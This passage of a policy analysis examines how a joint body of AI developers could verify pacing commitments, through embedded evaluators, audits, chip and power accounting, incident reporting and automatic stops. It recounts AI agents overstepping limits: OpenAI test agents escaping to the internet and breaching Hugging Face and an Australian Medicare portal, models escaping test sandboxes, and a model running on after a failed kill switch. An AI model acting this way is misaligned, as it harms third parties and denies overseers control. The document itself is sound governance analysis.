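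The other members can impose the loss themselves, without a court, by resuming racing when they discover a breach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cheater then loses 1 point per round, or 10 over ten rounds. If a single hidden breach would gain it 1 point, a chance of detection above about 9% is enough to deter it. But the cheater has to believe that the others will respond. If L is 30 and the cheater sees only a 50% chance that they will, its expected loss from detection is 15, and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 25% to 40%.

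The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose that an honest developer has a chance q of being wrongly accused and losing L anyway. Honesty is now worth −qL instead of 0, and the condition becomes

p > (G + qL)/(G + L).

If a member gains 10 from undetected cheating (G), loses 30 when accused (L), and has a 10% chance of being falsely accused when honest, detection has to be more than 32.5% likely to deter cheating. A false alarm can also lead the other members to resume racing.

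Delay is a bigger problem, because the formula assumes that a developer gains nothing from cheating once it is caught. A developer that has already finished its forbidden model can keep using it, so it gets the gain as well as the loss, and p must exceed G/L to deter it. If L is 30, p must exceed 33%. If L is 10, the developer breaks even when detection is certain, so no detection rate is high enough to deter it. But a long breach also gives inspectors more chances to notice it. A 10% chance of noticing a forbidden training run each month adds up to a 47% chance within six months.

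G is also uncertain. If the prospect of a permanent lead raised it from 10 to 1,000 while L stayed at 30, only a chance of detection above 97% would deter the developer. A company is made up of many people, and a team that quietly breaks a rule to meet a deadline may not have thought about L at all.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with employee-like access, could raise the chance of detecting breaches in training runs and internal deployment, which outsiders can barely see. In his September essay, Amodei wanted them to verify that the company keeps its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process and finished models. He called embedding evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

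He also wanted the evaluators to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised "employee-like access" too, and OpenAI soon added that assessors should have "editorial independence". But unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that in later negotiations, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers signed a letter setting out minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

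#### What Anthropic granted

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Employees may talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

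METR may publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto a publication, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories the two defined beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what was redacted, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

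Other evaluators have fewer rights, which depend on their tier:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

In October, METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was in the first tier and was reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report about chemical and biological weapons.

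METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share it when the stakes justify doing so.

Whether an evaluator needs to know a model's architecture depends on the promise being checked. An evaluator can check a limit on the size of training runs without knowing the architecture, using only records of which chips ran and for how long. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second carry out about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations if they run for 90 days at 40% of full speed. The architecture would matter a great deal for a promise about monitorability, because a developer could design a model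 that does more of its reasoning without writing it out.

#### What OpenAI granted

OpenAI announced its own programme, with four assessors, on 16 November. The details below come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which reproduces much of the announcement.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | A team of six for four months |
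| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessors are respectable and their tasks are useful, but they don't have employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which staff members Apollo may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist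 yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A more important omission for a joint body is that, as thezvi observes, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could do excellent work on deceptive models and never learn whether the company had broken a promise to delay a training run. Under the programme, p in the deterrence condition would then stay close to zero for that promise.

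Apollo's agreement also limits how it can use what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a run went past an agreed limit, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects the company from rumours, and other developers could still learn something from a refusal.

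Employees have to be willing to talk. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they may discourage others from talking. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, wrote that OpenAI was quietly walking back Altman's promise.

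#### The precedent of bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, and the reasoning for embedded evaluators is similar. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

American bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank can't withhold its records from them or make them leave, and their agencies can order it to change its behaviour. But the law generally keeps their findings confidential, so the public sees little of their work. METR can publish its conclusions but can't make Anthropic do anything.

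Banks also get many more examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In 2012, one American regulator alone had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase. They still didn't stop the bank's London traders from losing about $6 billion that year, partly because the bank had left information out of its reports.

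AI could help a small team review more material, but perhaps not reliably yet. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Silicon Valley Bank illustrates the last row of the deterrence table. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023. The supervisors had detected many of the problems, but the bank had suffered few consequences.

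### Money, friends and access

Critics doubt that evaluators can be independent of the companies they examine, mainly because of funding, personal ties and the companies' control of access.

The complaint about funding applies much more strongly to some evaluators than to others. In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better.

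Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. Accounting firms have faced the same conflict of interest. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts.

METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, although developers give it access and free use of their models. If it lost Anthropic's goodwill, it would lose access rather than income. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It doesn't seem short of funds, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six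 months.

Personal ties are harder to dismiss. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to decline the job by the standards of accounting. The conservative opinion site Hot Air goes further and alleges that the outside auditors are legally but not functionally separate from Anthropic.

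The best reply to this objection is that few people can do this work, and many of them have worked together for years. That explains the ties but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. American law bars senior bank examiners from taking a job at a bank they supervised until a year after they leave their post, and a joint body could reduce the conflict by requiring the same of evaluators. As Hot Air itself notes, evaluators could also come directly from the government under the law Amodei proposed in November. That would weaken the objection considerably.

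The third complaint is that companies choose their evaluators and can end the arrangement. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports her. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted the report.

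Expelling evaluators would attract attention, so the power to do it may be less useful to a company than it looks. A company can escape scrutiny less noticeably by narrowing the evaluators' task. Evaluators can make this more visible by publishing what they asked for and didn't get. METR has proposed transparency about limits on access, along with private staff interviews and timely publication. To prevent companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic has proposed a law that would create a system for rating and assigning evaluators, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

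Developers can ignore even a fully independent evaluator. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

A developer must reveal information to be verified, but not necessarily to everyone. Anthropic argues that publishing all its safety information would help malicious actors and expose commercial secrets. It therefore shows evaluators much more than the public sees, and the evaluators publish evidence and conclusions.

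A joint body could use an evaluator to check each member, because the other members mainly need the evaluator's conclusion. If OpenAI promised to stay below a limit, Anthropic would want to know whether it had done so, how the evaluator checked, and what the evaluator couldn't see, but it wouldn't need OpenAI's training data or code. Sharing information through an evaluator may also reduce the antitrust risk, since the companies wouldn't have to show one another their plans.

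A secret verdict would be much less useful, because other members can't respond to a breach that only the evaluator and the offender know about. Any consequence would have to come from the offender's own board. Redactions cause a milder version of this problem, because rivals may suspect that the redacted text hides a broken promise. METR's right to dispute Anthropic's redactions helps, and evaluators elsewhere could ask for the same right.

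Keeping some details of checks secret makes cheating harder. If a developer knows which records an evaluator will read each month, it can keep forbidden work out of them. The rules should be public, but the timing and choice of individual checks could stay confidential until the checks are done.

An evaluator shared by several companies can apply the same standard to all of them, but it might also carry trade secrets from one to another. One measure under discussion in October would have stopped evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Such separation guards against leaks but makes it harder to compare companies.

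### Audits and tests by rivals

An audit is a more limited check, in which an outside party compares a company's conduct with set criteria at a particular time. It needs less access than an embedded team, but a company can prepare for it, and the auditor may not learn what happens between visits.

Outside assessment has become much more serious in a few years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR and its predecessor at first only piloted evaluations with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, without formal arrangements or guaranteed access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a later exercise that assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. This is a useful precedent for a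 joint body because four competitors gave sensitive information to the same assessor.

Developers can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Each ran its own tests on the other's public models, looking for problems such as flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts at self-preservation. Each relaxed some external safeguards so the other could test the models themselves. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did well at respecting the priority of different instructions but less well at resisting jailbreaks.

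Rivals have the skills to test one another's models and a commercial reason to find faults. Anthropic's favourable verdict on OpenAI's o3 suggests that they can also be fair. But the tests did not cover any promises about training, internal use or pace. Both companies had released newer models by the time they published their results, so even the verdicts on released models were slightly out of date.

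Musk proposed in 2026 that developers test one another's models. If such tests became routine, they would work best for safeguards on released models, which a rival can test without special access. Testing unreleased models would catch problems earlier but would reveal those models to a competitor. Two companies that regularly test each other might also become lenient. A body could reduce that risk by having A test B, B test C and C test A, so that no company depends on a favourable report from the company it is judging. The body would still need an independent evaluator to check what happens inside the companies.

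### Checks between states

Governments will probably trust one another less than companies do. *Hot Air* predicts that no Chinese company will let Western auditors into its laboratories. If that is right, an agreement between the United States and China would need ways to check compliance that reveal less than an embedded evaluator would see. Most research on such methods starts with AI chips, because the largest training runs need many thousands of them and they are relatively easy to count.

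#### Counting chips and measuring power

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a state could declare its large data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors could then use unique identifiers to check that every declared chip was present. The paper also describes power accounting, in which inspectors compare a data centre's actual electricity use with what the declared chips should need.

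Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips, each needing 1.3 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. It should use about 130 megawatts at full load. If the meter shows 150, the extra 20 could power about 15,000 undeclared chips. But if the estimate could be wrong by 3%, the owner could hide about 3,000 chips within that error. Power accounting works better against large hidden clusters than small ones, and it works only if the hidden chips share the site's electricity supply.

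#### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to determine whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors might tell the two apart using high-level measurements such as power draw. Thousands of chips training one model work in step and constantly exchange data, while chips answering questions work in smaller groups and their workload changes with demand.

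This distinction is becoming less clear because in reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of answers and then learns from them, so much of the work resembles ordinary use. A state could also disguise a training run by changing when and how its chips communicate. More direct checks would use monitoring devices attached to the chips or security features built into them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists both among its six largely independent layers of verification, but some of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined attackers.

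#### Inspections and intelligence

A state that wants to cheat may do so at an undeclared site. Satellite images can help find such sites, including infrared images that show the heat large data centres give off. Suppliers' records, news reports and social media posts may also point to hidden construction, and inspectors can then visit suspicious places.

Inspections could be modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes. Its inspectors compare the design of a nuclear facility with the actual building, and similar checks could reveal hidden rooms full of chips. Cameras could show whether anyone moves chips or tampers with equipment between visits. A secret project would also need engineers, some of whom might talk to inspectors or defect.

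Several imperfect checks can together be enough to deter a breach. If each of six layers has only a 25% chance of detecting a breach and they are fully independent, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82%. With G at 10, that would deter a state that expected to lose more than about 2.2 if caught. But the layers are unlikely to be fully independent, because someone who can falsify the list of chips may also know where the cameras are.

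#### What is ready

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Satellite images, supplier records and other intelligence | In use for other purposes |
| Counting chips and checking building designs | Feasible now if states admit inspectors |
| Power accounting | Feasible now, but imprecise |
| Telling training from ordinary use | Needs development and tests against disguise |
| Monitoring devices and secure features on chips | Some still to be built, and much testing needed |

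Even after the last group is ready, replacing old chips will take time. If the number of AI chips doubled every year and nobody retired any, a quarter of them would still lack the new features two years after every new chip had them. Monitoring devices that inspectors could attach to existing chips would avoid much of this delay.

Until secure chips can check compliance automatically, states could give inspectors access instead. For example, inspectors who live at a data centre can do some of the same checks. This requires more trust, or more willingness to be watched, and some promises would still be hard to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors may easily confirm that a data centre is secure enough to prevent chip theft, but would find it harder to confirm that nobody could steal the model weights, and a country could run a stolen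 model on chips elsewhere.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, offers the strictest answer to gaps in verification. States would accept continuous on-site monitoring of their declared chip clusters. If the treaty's technical body decided it couldn't tell whether certain chips were doing forbidden work, their owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what it is computing. But the rule would also stop permitted work on the same chips, so states that want only to pace AI development would have a strong reason to pay for better monitoring first.

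## How fast a joint body has to act

Even with good checks, the members of a joint body may find out about a danger too late to do much about it. Response time, the time from a dangerous event to the moment the members have changed their conduct, is the sum of four parts:

response time = detection + reporting + deliberation + compliance

Detection ends when someone realises what has happened. Reporting ends when the people who can act on it have been told. Deliberation ends when those people have decided what to do, and compliance ends when they have done it.

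Suppose a developer takes 10 days to notice that one of its agents has hacked another company, and 5 more to tell the joint body. The members discuss the matter for 20 days and then take 2 days to shut down similar agents, so the total response time is 37 days. If they had agreed in advance to shut down such agents after any hack, it would have been about 17 days. Consultation adds time for deliberation, which an advance commitment reduces because the members have already made most of the decision. Neither shortens the 10 days of detection, which depend on how well the developer monitors its systems.

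Members can also stop first and talk afterwards. The discussion may still take 20 days, but it no longer adds to the response time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI first acknowledged the attack on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Most of the dates below come from its August technical report.

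| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents under test reach the open internet, and a team at OpenAI notices |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after unusual activity on an internal system |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | The attack ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
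| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face and contacts the company |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it |

OpenAI took nine days from 11 July to detect that its own agents were involved, and less than a day to tell Hugging Face. Deliberation was also short, since responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. Compliance took longer because OpenAI had to find every copy of the model. Counted from 11 July, the response time was 14 days, or 18 including a little-used copy that OpenAI found and shut down on 29 July.

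Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner than OpenAI did. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests detection on 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

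A joint body could not have stopped the attack once it was under way. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. No committee of rival companies is likely to meet and decide that quickly. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 17,600 actions over four and a half days, so even over the whole intrusion the members would have had less than a week to act.

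A joint body might have shortened the time it took to link the attack to OpenAI. Hugging Face's investigation found the address of an OpenAI system, but the two companies made the connection only when they compared findings on 20 July. If a joint body had collected such clues on 16 July and asked every developer to check them, OpenAI might have found the link up to four days sooner. The delay mattered because agents were still gaining access to more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The body would have to accept reports from companies that are not frontier developers, such as Hugging Face.

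The most useful time to act was probably before the attack. OpenAI's team noticed agents on the open internet 46 days before they entered Hugging Face, but nobody treated it as an emergency. The company conceded in August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If members had agreed to report any unplanned internet access, the team would not have had to judge how serious it was, and other developers could have checked their own tests in June. By September, Google, Anthropic and Meta had confirmed that models had escaped their test environments, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

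### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent entered a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The dates below are in Australian time.

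| Date | Event | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 29 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 5 |

The process took 88 days: 54 for detection, 29 for reporting, and five for the agency's own reporting, deliberation and compliance. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for public tip-offs at 2.42 in the morning, and nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on 19 September.

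OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the breach and sending its email to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The breach was also minor. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names but apparently no patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. This helps explain why nobody hurried, but OpenAI could not be sure how serious the breach was until the agency had checked its own systems.

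A joint body could have shortened the delay in reporting far more than any other delay. If each member and each government had named a contact who was always on duty, the email would not have waited in a public mailbox. If members had promised to warn a system's owner within three days of finding out that their agents had entered it, Services Australia would have known by mid-August.

The time taken to detect the breach would have been harder to shorten. OpenAI found it only because, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company searched back through billions of agent runs. A joint body could require all its members to make such a search whenever one reports a serious incident, but the search takes time. Monitoring agents while they work would be quicker, and OpenAI has since undertaken to do this more thoroughly.

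### How far models advance during a discussion

While the members deliberate, AI continues to improve. One way to measure this is the length of the tasks that models can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need for them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at roughly four months, or about 122 days. If that rate holds, task length grows over t days by

2^(t/122) − 1.

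METR's estimates of the doubling time have ranged from about three months, for models since 2024, to about seven, for the whole period since 2019. The choice makes a large difference:

| Length of the discussion | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11% | 8% | 5% |
| 60 days | 58% | 41% | 22% |
| 90 days | 98% | 67% | 34% |

If task length doubled every four months, it would have grown by about 65% in the 88 days between the Medicare breach and the closure of the portal. In the 20 months that the Frontier Model Forum's members took to sign an agreement on sharing information, it would have doubled five times, to 32 times its starting length. If the members of a joint body could accept 10% growth between a warning and a decision, they would have about 17 days to decide.

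The calculation assumes that progress is smooth and that the recent rate continues. But models improve in jumps, so during a two-week discussion there may be no change at all, or a developer may release a much stronger model. METR also considers its measurements unreliable for the most capable models, whose abilities are beyond the range of its tests. And danger may not rise in proportion to task length. A model that can do tasks 41% longer may be no more dangerous than before, or it may be able to finish an attack that earlier models could not.

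A joint body has weeks to respond to a general rise in capability, but an agent that is attacking someone needs to be stopped within hours, and only its developer or its victim can do that.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

A waiting period gives people a fixed time to study a new model before it speeds up further progress. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The law Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

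Suppose that each generation of models takes 120 days to build, and that work on the next one can begin only when the wait is over. The time from one generation to the next is then:

| Building time | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 120 days | 134 days | 180 days | 210 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 44 days | 90 days | 120 days |

If AI cut the building time to 30 days, a 90-day wait would lengthen each generation from 30 days to 120. The wait therefore matters most when recursive self-improvement is fastest. Even if building took no time, a developer could produce at most about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait and about 4 with a 90-day wait.

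The slowdown today would be much smaller than the table suggests, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If so, even a complete ban on that help would only about halve the pace, and a two-week wait for the newest model would slow it far less.

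Two weeks is also short compared with the time developers need to notice problems. OpenAI took 9 days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face and 54 days to find the Medicare breach. A 14-day wait would have been long enough to discover only the attack, while a 60-day wait would have been long enough for both. The comparison is loose because these incidents did not happen at the start of a waiting period, but it supports the longer wait.

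Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run delays the making of a model rather than the use of a finished one. The company moved the start from November to January and will delay it further if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The Straits Times reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

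This suggests that Anthropic is using the time, although the number of issues means little unless we know how serious they were. A rival would have trouble matching the delay because Anthropic has not published a test for when its progress is good enough. Parekh also notes that Amodei describes all these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

#### Too weak or harmful

Some critics want much more than this. thezvi calls Anthropic's overall standard of caution "woefully inadequate". He agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. A voluntary wait also binds only the company that adopts it. Google has said nothing comparable, and one of its executives, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

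Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder who thinks such rules protect the companies that propose them, calls the essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He sees the regulator as the plan's single point of failure. Fladgate reports a related concern from Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who warned that developers who seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules could look as if they were "moat digging".

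A waiting period would be a poor way to protect the leading companies, though, because it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and slow them while those behind caught up. Le Pogam's worry about the regulator is stronger, because an agency that can extend a wait indefinitely can stop a company's research without banning it. Congress could limit this power by capping the number of extensions and requiring the agency to give reasons that a court can review.

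### Reporting deadlines

Several laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The EU's code of practice asks for a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI has given itself six business days to make an incident public if it is ready for disclosure, and twelve if it needs a minor investigation.

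The next table shows when OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach if each deadline had applied and run from 12 August.

| Deadline | Latest date | Days before the actual email |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| EU code of practice, 5 days | 17 August | 24 |
| OpenAI, six business days | 20 August | 21 |
| SB 53, 15 days | 27 August | 14 |
| OpenAI, twelve business days | 28 August | 13 |

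Any of these deadlines would have helped, but the legal ones might not have applied. Most of the incidents SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and an intrusion into a statistics website involves none of these. All the deadlines also start when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer can avoid them by not looking for incidents.

Australia plans to go further with a law, announced on 10 November, that would require frontier developers to notify the government of incidents "rapidly" and would introduce a new regulator and significant penalties. A government review of the Medicare breach recommended considering deadlines that cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm notes that the government hasn't yet defined "rapidly" or "incident".

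The review also suggested exploring limits on how authorities can use a company's disclosure against it. These limits could matter as much as the deadline. Australian officials considered whether the Medicare breach was a crime, and a company that expects such an investigation will want its lawyers to read every sentence of a report before sending it. But a careless company may then escape punishment by confessing, so the protection should cover only the report and leave authorities free to use evidence they find elsewhere.

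#### The nuclear notification convention

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl early on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union didn't tell its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation on 28 April, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect that October.

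The convention deals with both delays that followed OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach. A state must notify others "forthwith" of an accident whose radiation could affect them, and share the information it has so far, such as the time, place and assumed cause. It sends further details later, so it doesn't have to finish investigating before warning them. Each state must also name a contact point that is available at all times.

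An AI body could easily copy both rules. A member might have to send a short notice, marked as unconfirmed, within 24 hours and a full report within 15 days. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September could carry similar notices between governments.

But the convention depends on states admitting to accidents. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that any of its plants had released it, and no country has accepted responsibility. Other countries could detect the ruthenium because it crossed borders, but a model that breaks the rules inside its developer's own network may leave no evidence that outsiders can find.

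### Stopping without a meeting

Stock exchanges have long had to respond to events faster than a committee can act. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. In March 2020, the 7% limit halted trading on four days, and trading resumed each time without anyone having to vote.

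China had a worse experience with the limits it introduced in January 2016, which stopped trading for 15 minutes at 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. Prices reached both limits on the first day, and again three days later within half an hour of the opening. Many observers thought the limits had made the falls worse, because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. The regulator suspended the scheme after four days.

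Developers might similarly rush to finish a training run before a capability threshold triggers a stop. A joint body also sees only what developers or evaluators report and can't switch off a data centre, whereas an exchange sees every price and controls the trading itself. Automatic stops should therefore work best when the triggering event is easy to establish and developers can't easily rush to finish work before it happens. For example, members could agree to suspend similar tests for three days and check their records whenever one of them confirms that its agent has entered another organisation's systems. The suspension would end automatically unless the members extended it.

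Automatic devices can fail too. Fladgate reports that on 20 September a kill switch did not work, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. This was presumably the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause.

For dangers that the rules don't cover, the members could authorise a few people to order a temporary stop. OpenAI is doing this internally, and promises in its technical report to settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart. A joint body would need someone on duty with similar authority, and a person at each developer who could carry out the order at night without first reaching the chief executive. To keep this power from growing, the members could limit each order to a few days and let a majority cancel it.

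#### How many members must agree

If extending a stop requires a vote, unanimity makes the slowest or most reluctant member decisive. Suppose that a body has six members. If the danger is real, each has an 80% chance of recognising it and voting to stop. If it isn't, each has a 10% chance of voting to stop by mistake. If they judge independently, the number of votes required has these effects:

| Votes needed to stop | Chance of stopping for a real danger | Chance of stopping for a false alarm |
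|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 47% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 11% |
| 4 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 26% | Almost none |

If the body required unanimity, it would miss about three in four real dangers. It could instead let any two members start a short pause and require four votes to extend it. The body could then act quickly, and it would still be hard to delay the industry for long by mistake.

However, rivals may not vote honestly. A developer that is behind would gain from stopping the leader, and two such developers could do so repeatedly. The body could require members who vote for a stop to observe it too, and limit each member to a few such votes a year. Members that rely on the same evidence will also tend to make the same mistakes, so a larger majority would give less protection than the table suggests.

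### The price of false alarms

Whether to stop before knowing the facts depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, h the harm per day if it is real and the activity continues, and c the cost per day of stopping for nothing. Stopping first is better if ph is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

p > c/(c + h).

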